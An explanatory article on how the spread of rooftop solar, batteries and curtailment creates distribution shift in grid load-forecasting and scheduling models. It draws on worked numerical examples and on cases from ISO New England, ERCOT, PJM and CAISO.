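# Distribution shift in grid-management algorithms as power systems decentralise

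## What do grid-management algorithms do, and what did the centralised grid teach them?

An electricity grid is a network of lines that connects power stations to customers, and an organisation called the system operator balances supply and demand on it minute by minute. System operators use algorithms to forecast how much electricity customers will need, to choose which power stations run, to test whether the grid could survive a fault and, in an emergency, to decide which customers lose power. Engineers built many of these algorithms for a grid in which a few large power stations supplied customers who only consumed electricity. Rooftop solar panels, batteries and other small resources are now changing both the grid and the data that describe it. Distribution shift is the statistical term for a difference between the data used to fit a model and the data it is later applied to. It can make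 a model less accurate even if nobody has changed the model.

### Balancing supply and demand

Storage can hold only part of the electricity that customers need, so power stations must produce most of it at the moment of use. Customers barely respond to prices in the short run, since most households pay a preset rate on a monthly bill. Operators must therefore run plants and lines so that supply equals demand at every moment and in every location, according to the *2024 Energy Primer*, an introduction to the industry from FERC, the US federal energy regulator. The frequency of the alternating current shows any imbalance, falling when demand exceeds generation and rising when generation exceeds demand.

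For most of the industry's history, electricity became cheaper per unit as plants grew, so utilities built larger and larger ones. A very large plant is hard to replace when it fails without warning, so utilities kept spare capacity in reserve. They later built lines to their neighbours to share these reserves, and FERC traces the origin of today's bulk grid to those connections.

A baseload plant is a large power station that runs at near-constant output. Nuclear stations are the standard example. Starting a baseload plant is slow and expensive, and LibreTexts' *Economic Dispatch and Operations of Electric Utilities* notes that operators may schedule one weeks or months ahead, based on a demand forecast. Other plants follow the daily rise and fall of demand, and a third group runs only during peaks.

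In a centralised grid, power flows one way, from large plants through high-voltage transmission lines to substations, then through local distribution networks to homes and businesses. Distributed energy resources (small generators, batteries and controllable loads connected to local networks) complicate this pattern. For example, a street with many solar panels may send power back through its substation at noon and draw power from it again at dusk.

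Underlying demand is the electricity customers consume, whatever its source. Measured load is what the grid must deliver, which is underlying demand minus the output of behind-the-meter solar (panels on the customer's side of the meter). If a house uses 2 kilowatts while its panels produce 1.5, its underlying demand is 2 kilowatts and its measured load is 0.5. If a cloud then cuts the panels' output to zero, measured load quadruples even though underlying demand has not changed. The operator usually sees only measured load, not the panels' output.

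The effect can push a region's midday load below its level in the middle of the night. *Unit Commitment and Dispatch* (Ma, 2024), training material for market participants in New England, shows this happening on 9 April 2023, a sunny day. The slides compare it with 4 April, a cloudy day when midday load stayed high. Some of the difference must come from the calendar, since 9 April was Easter Sunday and 4 April an ordinary Tuesday, but a holiday alone would not push midday load below the overnight level.

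### One operating day

The algorithms that grid operators use each day differ in how they produce their results. A learned model derives them from past data. A physical optimisation searches for the cheapest way to run the equipment within the laws of physics and each machine's limits. A fixed rule applies a threshold or procedure that engineers chose in advance, and it stays the same until someone changes it.

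ISO New England, the system operator for the six New England states, prepares for each day by first forecasting load, and publishes the forecast at 05:30 and 09:30 the day before. Learned models usually do this forecasting, with people overseeing them. A spokesperson told S&P Global (*US energy transition, extreme weather creating power demand forecasting challenges*, 2023) that the operator runs several models, blends their outputs with an algorithm, and gives the result to human forecasters, who produce the final figure.

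The operator next schedules generation. Generators submit their offers by 10:30, and by 13:30 the operator publishes a schedule of which ones will be on or off in each hour, a decision called unit commitment. At 17:00 the operator makes a further assessment and adds generators if reliability requires them. Algorithms have handled unit commitment since the 1970s. Ma calculates that 32 generators over 24 hours allow about 10 to the power of 231 combinations of on and off, far too many to try one by one, so the software uses mathematical optimisation to find a workable, low-cost combination.

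A small example from the same slides shows how closely the schedule depends on the load figure. Three generators are available for one hour:

| Generator | Cost per MWh | Minimum output | Maximum output | Start-up and no-load cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | 50 MW | 100 MW | $2,000 |
| Y | $30 | 100 MW | 150 MW | $1,000 |
| Z | $40 | 75 MW | 300 MW | $0 |

For a load of 100 MW, the cheapest choice is X alone, at $3,000. For 101 MW, X alone is too small, and X with either of the others would produce at least 125 MW, which is too much. The cheapest choice is then Y alone, at $4,030, about a third more. Real systems have more generators and smoother costs, but a good schedule still depends on an accurate load figure. The schedule is also hard to undo, because many generators must stay on for a minimum time once started. In the full-day example in the slides, some units have minimum run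 times of 24 hours, and 12 of the 32 stay on all day.

On the day itself, the operator adjusts the output of the running generators every five minutes. This step, real-time dispatch, is also an optimisation. Ferris (2026), in *Markets and Pricing*, writes it as a minimisation of total cost,

min Σ cⱼ(Pⱼ),

where Pⱼ is the output of generator j and cⱼ its cost function. The minimisation has to satisfy several constraints. At every point of the network, generation plus the power flowing in must equal demand plus the power flowing out, with an allowance for losses on the lines. The flow on each line depends on the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends, so an operator cannot simply send power down whichever line is convenient. Each line and machine also has limits. Nothing in this formulation comes from fitting to past data. It needs a good picture of present demand, however,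 and operators build that picture from meters and from a state estimator, a program that infers the condition of the whole network from the measurements available.

Operators also have to know whether the grid would stay stable if a component failed. To check, they normally use physical equations to simulate the sudden loss of a line or generator, then compare the results with fixed limits on flow, voltage and frequency. These checks are slow. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that serves about 90% of the load in Texas, describes the optimisation that accounts for possible failures as so computationally demanding that staff have to limit how many cases they study in real time.

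If generation still falls short after all this, or lines are about to overload, the remaining step is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to keep supplying the rest. In the fastest form, relays in substations automatically disconnect preset blocks of customers when frequency falls to a preset level. A slower form is an instruction from the control room. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, gave one in 2022 when a derecho, a fast-moving windstorm, hit the network of American Electric Power. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that PJM's tools and procedures suit the typical case of one possible failure and one overloaded element. The storm left 16 transmission lines or other elements out of service, with 10 possible further failures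 to guard against and several limits at risk at once. Procedures, like trained models, can become mismatched to the conditions they are used in.

### What it means to fit a model to history

To fit a model to history is to choose its numbers so that its output comes as close as possible to what happened in the past. The simplest case, which ERCOT uses as an illustration, is a straight line relating demand to factors such as temperature and time of day. For summer afternoons such a line might be

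L = a + bT,

where L is load in megawatts and T is temperature. The usual fitting procedure takes past afternoons and picks the values of a and b that make the sum of the squared errors, Σ(Lₜ − a − bTₜ)², as small as possible. Suppose it arrives at b = 200. The model will then add 200 MW to its forecast for every extra degree.

That 200 reflects the air conditioners, buildings, habits and solar panels that existed in the years covered by the data, and it can change as they do. Neural networks and gradient boosting can fit much more complicated relations than a straight line, but their numbers also come from past data. (Gradient boosting adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.) Both methods are weakest where that data contains few examples. *Load Forecasting Initiative*, from the US power-industry research institute EPRI, describes modern forecasts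 as accurate on average but liable to struggle in extreme events such as the winter storm of December 2022.

The centralised grid was a good source of data for such models because several of its features were stable. Load followed the weather and the calendar. According to FERC, load in most US regions peaks on late afternoons during summer heat waves, weekend load is lower than weekday load, and even Mondays and Fridays can differ from the days between them. With little generation behind the meter, measured load nearly equalled underlying demand, so a model fitted to meter readings effectively modelled consumption.

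Operators could also see generation. When utilities first pooled their plants, members gave a common operator each unit's costs and status, which the operator's software used. Operators get no such reports from rooftop panels. Walter and colleagues point out that PJM sees load totals by zone or pricing point, while local utilities hold the customer-level data.

On the centralised grid, power flowed in one direction, down from the substation, which made local networks predictable enough to run with few instruments. NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* reports that distribution companies in many parts of Germany often know very little about the state of individual lines. This lack of information is less tolerable when power may flow in either direction.

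The large plants also supplied inertia, the energy stored in their heavy rotating parts, which turn in step with the grid's frequency. If a power station fails, this energy slows the fall in frequency and gives other plants time to respond. Engineers assumed this slower fall when they set protection thresholds and response times, so inertia matters more as an assumption in fixed rules than as a pattern in training data.

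These regularities were never perfect. In the spring of 2020, pandemic restrictions cut PJM's weekday peak load by 10.4% on average. US electricity demand fell by about 4% over the whole year, as commercial and industrial use dropped and residential use rose slightly. Forecasters therefore had to deal with a change in how load followed the calendar well before rooftop solar was widespread in most places. Unlike the pandemic, rooftop solar is a lasting and growing change.

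### Where operators use machine learning, and where they are trying it

Recent accounts from grid operators suggest that forecasting is the established use of machine learning. Zheng (2025), in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, calls load forecasting the most successful application of machine learning in grid operations. Zheng is chief technologist at ISO New England, which has used neural networks to forecast load up to seven days ahead for more than 20 years. Its target for short-term forecast error is 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August, but the slides do not show how often the forecasts meet it. New York's grid operator told S&P Global in 2023 that it also uses neural networks in its day-ahead load forecast.

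In Texas, ERCOT has deployed learned models to forecast how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible loads will draw. The forecasts range from two hours to a week ahead, and the main one averages the results of seven kinds of model. ERCOT also lists detecting pricing anomalies among its deployed uses, but according to the detailed account, a rule-based method still does this while staff develop a learned replacement. ERCOT lists three other applications only as potential uses: faster real-time optimisation, correcting the existing inertia forecast, and detecting distributed resources from dips in substation load.

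Machine learning also has uses in grid management outside forecasting. ISO New England has developed a control-room tool that uses learned models and the weather forecast to estimate how likely each transmission line is to fail. The tool alerts operators to the risk, and they decide how to respond. Its chatbot for internal documents was a pilot in October 2025, and its work on generative AI for stability assessment was a research collaboration with Harvard University. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* says operators already use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, but it doesn't name any of those operators.

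Further from the control room, the evidence comes from trials. The German utility Stadtwerk am See tested AI-based control of a low-voltage network in a simulation using data from an industrial estate, which NS Energy reports as a success. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects, several of them aimed at grid operations. The work presented at the launch included models that learn how a network behaves so that operators need not solve each case from scratch. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports a speed-up of as much as a thousandfold, but that claim comes from a scientist whose own teams build these models, and it concerns studies of new connections, not live dispatch.

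Most of these accounts come from the United States, and the operators are all describing their own work. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a wider survey by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, drew on 109 participants in 26 countries, including 58 system operators. But the survey dates from late 2022 and early 2023 and covered applications under consideration as well as those in use, so the five use cases CIGRE selected, which include stability assessment and congestion management, are not evidence of routine operation. More recent reporting is consistent with a narrower range of current uses. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance work, and that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back other uses.

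PJM's abandoned trials suggest that projects often stall for reasons other than accuracy. Its staff found that a gradient-boosting model forecast some of the power exchanged with neighbouring grids very well, and they planned to put it into production. But the volunteers who had built it had other jobs and nobody was free to evaluate and maintain it, so PJM ended the project. Another model read outage tickets to predict when new equipment would go live, but the text needed too much preparation, which differed for each company, so people still make those predictions. PJM researchers also combined an optimisation with a learned grouping method to propose which local circuits to cut during load shedding. The tests succeeded, but Walter and colleagues write that an operator would still have to verify each plan before it was issued.

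## In what ways does decentralisation change the data?

A forecasting model relates inputs to an outcome. Let x stand for the inputs, such as temperature, sunshine and the day of the week, and y for the outcome, such as measured load. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it always splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x).

The joint distribution of inputs and loads is the product of P(x), how often each set of inputs occurs, and P(y|x), the probability of each load given those inputs. If the joint distribution differs between training and use, at least one of these two factors has changed.

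Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of the inputs (or covariates), while P(y|x) stays the same. Hotter summers are an example if 35-degree days become more common but people cool their homes on those days as they did before. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift a natural assumption where the inputs cause the outcome, as weather causes load. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so that the same weather on the same kind of day goes with a different load.

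Papers use the terms "concept shift" and "concept drift" differently. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, sets out a popular taxonomy in which a change in P(y|x) counts as concept shift if P(x) stays fixed, while many changes in both go into a leftover category. *Overview of Wind and Photovoltaic Data Stream Classification and Data Drift Issues* (2024) uses "concept drift" only for changes in both and has another name for a change in P(y|x) alone. The broadest usage counts any change in P(y|x) as concept shift, whether or not P(x) changes. This usage suits power systems best because P(x) and P(y|x) tend to change together there.

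### Growing solar capacity

Suppose underlying demand depends only on w, the weather and the calendar, and call it D(w). Let C be the installed capacity of behind-the-meter solar, s the sunshine, and g(s) the output per unit of capacity, which runs from 0 at night to nearly 1 in ideal conditions. Measured load is then

y = D(w) − C g(s).

An operator fits a model when capacity is C₀, using weather, calendar and sunshine as inputs. With enough data and a flexible model, the fit approaches D(w) − C₀ g(s). Capacity then grows to C₁, and nobody changes the model. The residual, forecast minus actual value, is

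[D(w) − C₀ g(s)] − [D(w) − C₁ g(s)] = (C₁ − C₀) g(s).

Demand cancels out of the forecast error, leaving the added solar capacity multiplied by the output per unit of capacity. This product is never negative while capacity grows, so the model over-forecasts net demand whenever the sun shines.

Take an invented system with an underlying demand of 20,000 MW at midday, a solar capacity of 4,000 MW and an average midday g of 0.5. Doubling the capacity has this effect on an average midday:

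| Solar capacity | Solar output | Measured load | Forecast of the model fitted at 4,000 MW | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 18,000 MW | 18,000 MW | 0 |
| 8,000 MW | 4,000 MW | 16,000 MW | 18,000 MW | 2,000 MW |

The average over-forecast of 2,000 MW is 12.5% of the load the grid actually has to deliver. The error on a given day depends on how sunny it is.

In practice, the training data span years in which capacity was already growing. If capacity rose steadily from 2,000 to 4,000 MW over those years, the forecasts of a model without capacity among its inputs will reflect an average of about 3,000 MW. On its first day of use, the model will therefore over-forecast average midday net demand by 500 MW.

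Solar capacity has grown on this scale in New England, from less than 80 MW in 2010 to about 7,300 MW at the end of 2023, according to ISO New England's *Solar Power Impact*. Even a few months of growth can matter. In the data given to entrants in a 2024 forecasting competition, solar capacity in the east of England never exceeded 2,609 MW. By the day before scoring began, it had reached 2,741 MW, about 5% more. Pu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*, report that models trained only on the older data became less effective. They describe the effect of the added capacity on solar output as nearly linear, as the formula predicts. In the invented system, a 5% rise would add 100 MW to the average midday residual.

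### Why the type of shift depends on the inputs

If the inputs are only weather, calendar and sunshine, the doubling of capacity causes concept shift. The load on an average spring midday used to be 18,000 MW and is now 16,000 MW, so P(y|x), the distribution of load given the inputs, has changed.

If the inputs include C, P(y|x) stays the same, because y = D(w) − C g(s) holds both before and after the growth. Only P(x) changes, because C rises from 4,000 to 8,000. The same growth in rooftop solar therefore causes concept shift in a model that omits C and covariate shift in one that includes it.

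Tasche proves a general version of this point for yes-or-no outcomes. Covariate shift is guaranteed to remain covariate shift after an input is removed only if the remaining inputs hold all the information about the outcome that the full set held. Weather and calendar inputs do not meet this condition because they do not show how many solar panels are on roofs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) similarly describes changes in P(y|x) as common in tabular data because variables are missing or hidden.

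Adding capacity to the inputs does not guarantee a correct forecast, because 8,000 MW lies beyond the training range. If capacity stood at 4,000 MW throughout the training data, the data don't show what a change in capacity does. If capacity varied, a model that multiplies it by sunshine can extend the relation correctly. A decision tree splits its inputs at thresholds inside the training range, so it treats 8,000 MW like the highest capacity in its training data, and the 2,000 MW error remains.

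The definitions of covariate and concept shift become hard to apply outside the training range. Training data do not determine P(y|x) for an x that never occurred in them, so there is no old relation to compare with the new one. Tasche's proof excludes such cases. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) handles them by using optimal transport to pair points in the old data with points in the new data, then comparing the outcomes within each pair. In practice, a grid operator needs to know whether the model's form extends correctly to capacities beyond those in its training data.

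British data show that leaving installed capacity out of a forecasting model can make it less accurate. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (Browell and Fasiolo, 2021) multiplies forecast sunshine by installed solar capacity and uses the product, which is effectively C g(s), as an input. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues, 2023) fits a similar model to data up to the end of 2018. Removing the solar and wind capacities from that model's inputs raised its error in 2019 by more than 10%. The test covers one year and removes solar and wind capacity together, but it uses real load from the 14 regions of Great Britain.

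A total capacity figure can also be too coarse because, as *SolarBoost* (Geng and Gu, 2025) points out, panels in different places get different weather. Suppose the invented system's first 4,000 MW is split evenly between coast and inland, and the next 4,000 MW all goes inland. On a day when g is 0.8 on the coast and 0.2 inland, the original panels produce 2,000 MW. A forecaster who knows only that total capacity has doubled will expect 4,000 MW, but the actual output is 2,000 × 0.8 + 6,000 × 0.2 = 2,800 MW.

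Geng and Gu had official monthly capacity figures, but many local network operators lack data this good. Gouveia, Hashmi and colleagues (2026), in *Importance of Aggregated DER Installed Capacity in Distribution Networks*, describe registers that become less useful over time because owners replace or upgrade equipment without reporting it. The same problem affects batteries, heat pumps and vehicle chargers, each of which adds its own capacity term to the equation for load.

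Household meters usually don't show how much solar power a home generates, because most homes with solar have one meter, which records only consumption minus generation. A reading of 0.5 kW could come from a house that uses 2 kW and generates 1.5 kW, or from one that uses 1 kW and generates 0.5 kW. In *Behind-the-Meter Photovoltaic Visibility from Net Smart Meters*, Zheng and Wang (2026) trained models to separate the two quantities, using data from 299 homes around Sydney where both were recorded. Over a later half-year, the best model's average daylight error was 0.104 kW on homes from the training set and 0.185 kW on homes outside it. Roofs, shading and habits differ from house to house, so a model can face distribution shift when it is applied to new homes as well as when conditions change over time.

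### Values that never occurred before

When a local network exports power, its measured load becomes negative, which never happens in data recorded while power flowed only one way. The invented system's average midday load would reach zero only at a capacity of 40,000 MW, but single regions reach zero much sooner. De Vilmarest and colleagues find that measured load in North Scotland is often below zero. The cause there is mostly wind. *Additive Covariance Matrix Models* (2022) reports that the wind capacity connected to Scotland's local networks is far above regional demand.

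Negative load, meaning a net export of power, violates unstated assumptions in some forecasting methods. A single decision tree forecasts an average of past values, so it can't forecast an export if its training data contain none. A model of the logarithm of load can't forecast negative load at all. Percentage error, the usual measure of forecast accuracy, also fails because it can grow without limit as load nears zero, and de Vilmarest and colleagues chose a different measure for this reason.

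The daily pattern of load can also change while its values stay within their old range. New England's midday load first fell below its overnight level in April 2018, and did so again on 9 April 2023. On Thanksgiving 2018, load peaked after sunset instead of in the morning, when people turn on their ovens, which ISO New England had not seen since at least 2000. Each hourly value may have been unremarkable, but their order was new, and order matters for scheduling because plants need time to start and stop.

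### Curtailment and missing output

Curtailment means producing less than the weather allows, either because the network cannot carry the power or because the price is too low. If L is the limit on output, the record contains the smaller of C g(s) and L. Statisticians call such data censored, because they do not show how much the panels could have produced above L.

Suppose the invented system has 8,000 MW of solar capacity, with output limited to 5,000 MW. On a bright day with g at 0.8, the panels could produce 6,400 MW, but recorded output is 5,000 MW. A model fitted to such days estimates output as 0.625 MW per MW of capacity. If a new line later removes the limit, measured load on the next bright day will be 1,400 MW below the forecast, although neither the panels nor the weather has changed.

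Forecasters know this problem best from wind farms, which have their own meters. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026) deals with Belgian offshore wind, where leaving curtailed output in the data would bias forecasts downwards. The forecasters used public records of balancing orders to identify 2.3% of observations as curtailed. No records existed for cuts ordered by the owners' market representatives, so the forecasters grouped observations by wind speed and dropped the lowest 5% in each group, which removed a further few per cent. The rule is a reasonable guess, but it discards low output whatever the cause, including data from breakdowns that a forecaster might want to keep.

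Sometimes the data change because of events in another country. *Sequential Methods for Error Correction of Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts* (2025) describes Danish turbines that stopped because of a bottleneck in the German grid. Forecasters could identify such a stop from the volume of cross-border trade, but that figure becomes available too late to use in a day-ahead forecast.

Voluntary curtailment is even harder to observe. In *Do wind and solar curtail at negative electricity prices?*, Hirth (2026) notes that no statistic records it, so he estimates it for Germany by taking the output that past weather would have allowed and subtracting actual output and the cuts that network operators ordered. When prices were below −50 euros per MWh in 2025, about half of the wind capacity with a reason to stop did so. Only 39% of solar generation had such a reason, mainly because many small systems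 receive a fixed tariff whatever the market price, and 6% of solar generation stopped. Any error in the weather estimate would affect these figures, but the gap between wind and solar is large.

The relation between weather and output depends on subsidy rules. A generator paid a premium of €40 per MWh gains by running until the price falls below −€40. If the government removes the premium, the same generator has reason to stop when the price reaches zero. The data would then contain a concept shift that no weather variable can explain.

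### Feedback from the operator's own decisions

Unlike clouds, batteries and electric vehicles can respond to forecasts, because they can respond to prices, and prices depend partly on what operators and traders expect. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave the name "performative" to predictions that change the outcome they are about, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers to another road. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), treats this as distribution shift caused by the model, in which the distribution of the data depends on the parameters of the model in use.

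Take the invented system at dusk, with no solar output and an underlying demand still at 20,000 MW. Assume that a high load forecast raises the evening price, and that batteries discharge β megawatts for every megawatt by which the forecast F exceeds 18,000. Measured load is then

y = 20,000 − β(F − 18,000).

If batteries discharge an extra 0.5 MW for each extra megawatt of forecast load (β = 0.5), a forecast of 20,000 MW leads to 1,000 MW of discharge and a load of 19,000 MW. If the operator refits the model to that outcome and forecasts 19,000 MW, prices are lower, fewer batteries discharge and load is 19,500 MW. Repeated refitting converges on 19,333 MW, where forecast and outcome agree. If β is 1.5, the forecast never converges. A forecast of 20,000 MW leads to a load of 17,000 MW, but when the operator then forecasts 17,000 MW, no batteries discharge and load returns to 20,000 MW. In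 this case new data make the model worse, because each refit uses the batteries' reaction to the last forecast as if it were underlying demand.

Research on electricity markets has studied parts of this loop. *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage* (2025) uses New York prices and assumes that charging raises the price and discharging lowers it. *Parametric and Generative Forecasts of EPEX Day-Ahead Energy Market Curves* (2026) distinguishes the price without a large storage operator from the price after the operator has acted, and only the latter would appear in historical data. On the demand side, *Short-term Forecasting of Price-responsive Loads Using Inverse Optimization* (2016) simulated buildings with heat pumps and found a non-linear relation between price and total load.

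All three rely on simulation or assumed responses, so they show that the loop is possible but not how strong it is on a working grid. Hirth's German figures suggest that it is weak for rooftop solar today. Almost all households there pay a fixed retail price, so their bills don't change when the wholesale price turns negative. Tariffs that follow the market would strengthen the loop, and a model fitted before they were introduced would have no examples of how households respond.

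### Changes in network layout

Operators can reroute power by opening and closing switches. Suppose a local company moves 5 MW of customer load from one substation to another. A model of the first substation will then over-forecast by 5 MW and a model of the second will under-forecast by 5 MW, even though total load and customer behaviour haven't changed.

Centralised grids also had switches, but decentralisation gives operators more reason to use them, since rerouting power can relieve a line that local solar or vehicle charging has overloaded. It also makes the effects of switching harder to predict. Customers transferred to another substation bring their solar panels with them, so that substation's midday load may fall while its evening load rises. Gouveia and colleagues add that models of low-voltage networks are often incomplete and that companies rarely check connections after installation.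 A forecaster may therefore see a jump in the data without any record of the switching that caused it.

### Gradual, sudden and seasonal change

Installed capacity usually changes over months to years. The error this adds to a model each day is too small to notice, but it builds up until someone refits the model.

Switching and rule changes take effect immediately. From December 2022 to June 2023, Germany reclaimed part of the revenue of supported generators above 1 MW. The charge was based on the average monthly price, so according to Hirth's analysis, a generator could gain by stopping even when the current price was positive. That incentive began and ended with the charge. A long outage has a similar effect. The Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm had a planned outage during the forecasting competition that Pu and colleagues entered, and the training data contained no similar outage. *DA-LSTM*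 (Bayram, Aupke and colleagues, 2023) lists slower causes, such as new appliances and electric vehicles, alongside pandemic lockdowns, which changed consumption within days.

Seasonal change need not count as distribution shift for a model fitted to several full years of data with the date among its inputs, because the training data already include it. A model fitted only to winter data will be subject to covariate shift in spring. Solar growth complicates this, because New England's lowest midday loads come in spring, when mild weather keeps demand low and cool panels work well under a high sun. Installed solar capacity is also higher each spring than the last, so the previous spring's data are only a partial guide.

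Seasonal changes can also hide a shift. In the Sydney study, most models had lower errors in the later half-year than on held-out days from the training period. Zheng and Wang attribute this to differences in season and sunshine, so a falling error does not prove that a model still fits.

### What is not a shift caused by decentralisation

Forecasters have to predict the sunshine too, and they sometimes get it wrong. Let ŝ be the forecast sunshine and s the actual sunshine. The residual of the old model becomes

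(C₁ − C₀) g(s) + C₀ [g(s) − g(ŝ)].

The first term comes from the shift and makes the forecast too high whenever the sun shines. The second is ordinary weather error, which can be positive or negative and averages about zero if the weather forecast is unbiased.

Errors in the weather forecast also cause larger errors in the load forecast as panels spread, even in a model with the right capacity. If the forecast of g is off by 0.1, the load forecast is off by 400 MW at a capacity of 4,000 MW and by 800 MW at 8,000 MW. ISO New England has included behind-the-meter solar in its daily load forecast since 2019 and still has trouble when the clouds differ from the forecast. Larger errors are therefore weak evidence that a model is out of date. Errors that keep the same sign in the same conditions are better evidence, though it takes a statistical test to distinguish them from chance.

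Load growth shifts the data even when the grid does not decentralise. Suppose a data centre that draws a constant 2,000 MW joins the invented system, and a large power station supplies it. The old model now under-forecasts by 2,000 MW at every hour, which is a concept shift even though the grid works as it did before. If solar capacity also doubles, the two errors cancel on an average midday, because actual load is 20,000 + 2,000 − 4,000 = 18,000 MW, as forecast. The model is still 2,000 MW too low at night, so an operator who checked only midday would miss the error.

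In real records, the effects of decentralisation are mixed with those of other changes. de Vilmarest and colleagues kept one model unchanged from the end of 2018. On a scale where 1 is no better than always forecasting the average load, its error rose from 0.356 in 2019 to 0.485 in 2020 and 0.635 in 2021. Local generation and daily life under the pandemic both changed over those years, and the totals do not show how much each contributed to the rise in error.

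## Why do load forecasts go wrong as rooftop solar spreads?

A load-forecasting model with no input for solar output predicts load as though every day had average sunshine. Its forecasts are too high on clear days and too low on cloudy ones, even if nobody installs another panel. Growing solar capacity adds the steady over-forecast derived in the previous section.

*Improving Solar and Load Forecasts by Reducing Operational Uncertainty* (Monforte, Fordham and colleagues, 2019) documented this problem at CAISO, the system operator for most of California. Most of the team worked for Itron, which built CAISO's forecasting models, and the California Energy Commission paid for the study.

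### California's forecasting system

CAISO forecast load separately for several zones, with 193 models per zone. A neural network first forecast the day's total energy use from the calendar and the weather. Then 96 regressions, one for each quarter-hour of the day, combined that total with further calendar and weather inputs to produce day-ahead forecasts. Another 96 regressions produced hour-ahead forecasts, also using the latest measured loads.

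CAISO used only the hour-ahead models to forecast load up to two hours ahead and only the day-ahead models beyond four hours, gradually shifting the weights in between. It updated the forecasts every 15 minutes and ran them up to ten days ahead. The weather inputs were temperature and humidity forecasts for about 24 stations, and none of the models used solar output.

CAISO had no measurements of rooftop solar output, live or after the event, so it could not simply have added that output. It calculated load from meters on grid-connected power stations and on the lines to neighbouring regions, so rooftop output appeared only as a fall in load.

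Records of the panels were also incomplete. Clean Power Research, the subcontractor that estimated solar output, had usable specifications for about 186,000 systems, or 43% of those online. A public state register gave the location only by zip code, and the tilt and direction for only 30% of systems. The subcontractor therefore scaled up the output of the systems it had specifications for, assuming the rest were similar.

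### How average sunshine gets into the model

CAISO fits its regressions by least squares, which works much like averaging. If a model had to forecast the same load for every spring midday, the least-squares forecast would be the average of past spring midday loads.

The invented system from the previous section has an underlying demand of 20,000 MW at midday and 4,000 MW of solar capacity. In this example, solar output is 3,000 MW on a clear day and 500 MW on a cloudy day, and there are three clear days for every two cloudy ones. Average solar output is then 2,000 MW, so the model forecasts a load of 18,000 MW every day. The actual load is 17,000 MW on a clear day, a residual of +1,000 MW, and 19,500 MW on a cloudy day, a residual of −1,500 MW.

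These residuals have an average size of 1,200 MW, but the positive and negative ones cancel out over the five days, so an operator who looked only at the average error would find nothing wrong.

If solar capacity doubles, clear-day output rises to 6,000 MW and cloudy-day output to 1,000 MW:

| Solar capacity | Capacity when the model was fitted | Forecast | Clear-day residual | Cloudy-day residual | Average residual |
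|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 MW | 4,000 MW | 18,000 MW | +1,000 MW | −1,500 MW | 0 |
| 8,000 MW | 4,000 MW | 18,000 MW | +4,000 MW | −1,000 MW | +2,000 MW |
| 8,000 MW | 8,000 MW | 16,000 MW | +2,000 MW | −3,000 MW | 0 |

The second row shows the bias that the growth in rooftop solar adds to the forecast. Refitting the model removes this bias, as the third row shows, but the errors on clear and cloudy days are then twice as large as they were at the start. Refitting on new data cannot correct those errors while the model has no information about sunshine.

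CAISO's models captured some of solar's effect indirectly through temperature, since sunny days tend to be warmer. But this distorts their estimate of how temperature affects load. Suppose air conditioning adds 200 MW of demand per degree, and each extra degree also tends to come with 50 MW more solar output. A model without a solar input will then add only 150 MW per degree. On a day that is 10 degrees warmer than average but no sunnier, load rises by 2,000 MW and the forecast by only 1,500 MW. This error is called omitted-variable bias, and here it grows with solar capacity.

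The same overlap makes it hard to measure how much solar reduces load. Monforte and colleagues added estimated solar output to the regressions and expected a coefficient of −1, since a megawatt of rooftop output should replace a megawatt from the grid. Instead, the models lowered the load forecast by about 50% of estimated solar output between 08:00 and noon, and by about 77% between noon and 16:00.

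Sunny weather increases air conditioning use, the solar estimates could be wrong, and people with panels may use more electricity because it feels free. The regressions cannot separate these causes, so the team did not conclude that panels displace less grid power than they produce.

Some of the coefficients implied that solar raises evening load, by about 840 MW at 19:00 in the sunniest conditions. The team suggested that customers had changed their behaviour. The 19:00 coefficient may also partly reflect air conditioning, because panels produce much power at that hour only around midsummer, when evenings are hot.

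### When the missing input matters most

The hour-ahead models were less exposed to this problem because they started from recent load. If clouds cover the panels at 11:00, measured load is already high and the forecast for 11:15 starts from that level. Most of the error then comes from changes in sunshine during those 15 minutes. The day-ahead models had no such starting point, which matters because operators schedule slow-starting plants a day ahead.

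To see where solar information would help most, Monforte and colleagues divided the standard deviation of estimated solar output by the standard deviation of load at each time of day. The ratio peaked in mid-morning for all three of the state's large utilities:

| Utility | Peak ratio | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas & Electric | 0.22 | 4.8% |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 0.20 | 4.0% |
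| Southern California Edison | 0.13 | 1.7% |

If solar output varied independently of everything else, its share of the variance in load would be the square of the ratio of its standard deviation to that of load. Even a small share can be a large part of forecast error, because the calendar and temperature already explain most of the variation in load. Suppose load has a standard deviation of 2,000 MW and solar output has one of 440 MW, a ratio of 0.22. Solar then accounts for only about 5% of the variance in load, but if all the other causes of forecast error together have a standard deviation of 300 MW, it is the largest source of error.

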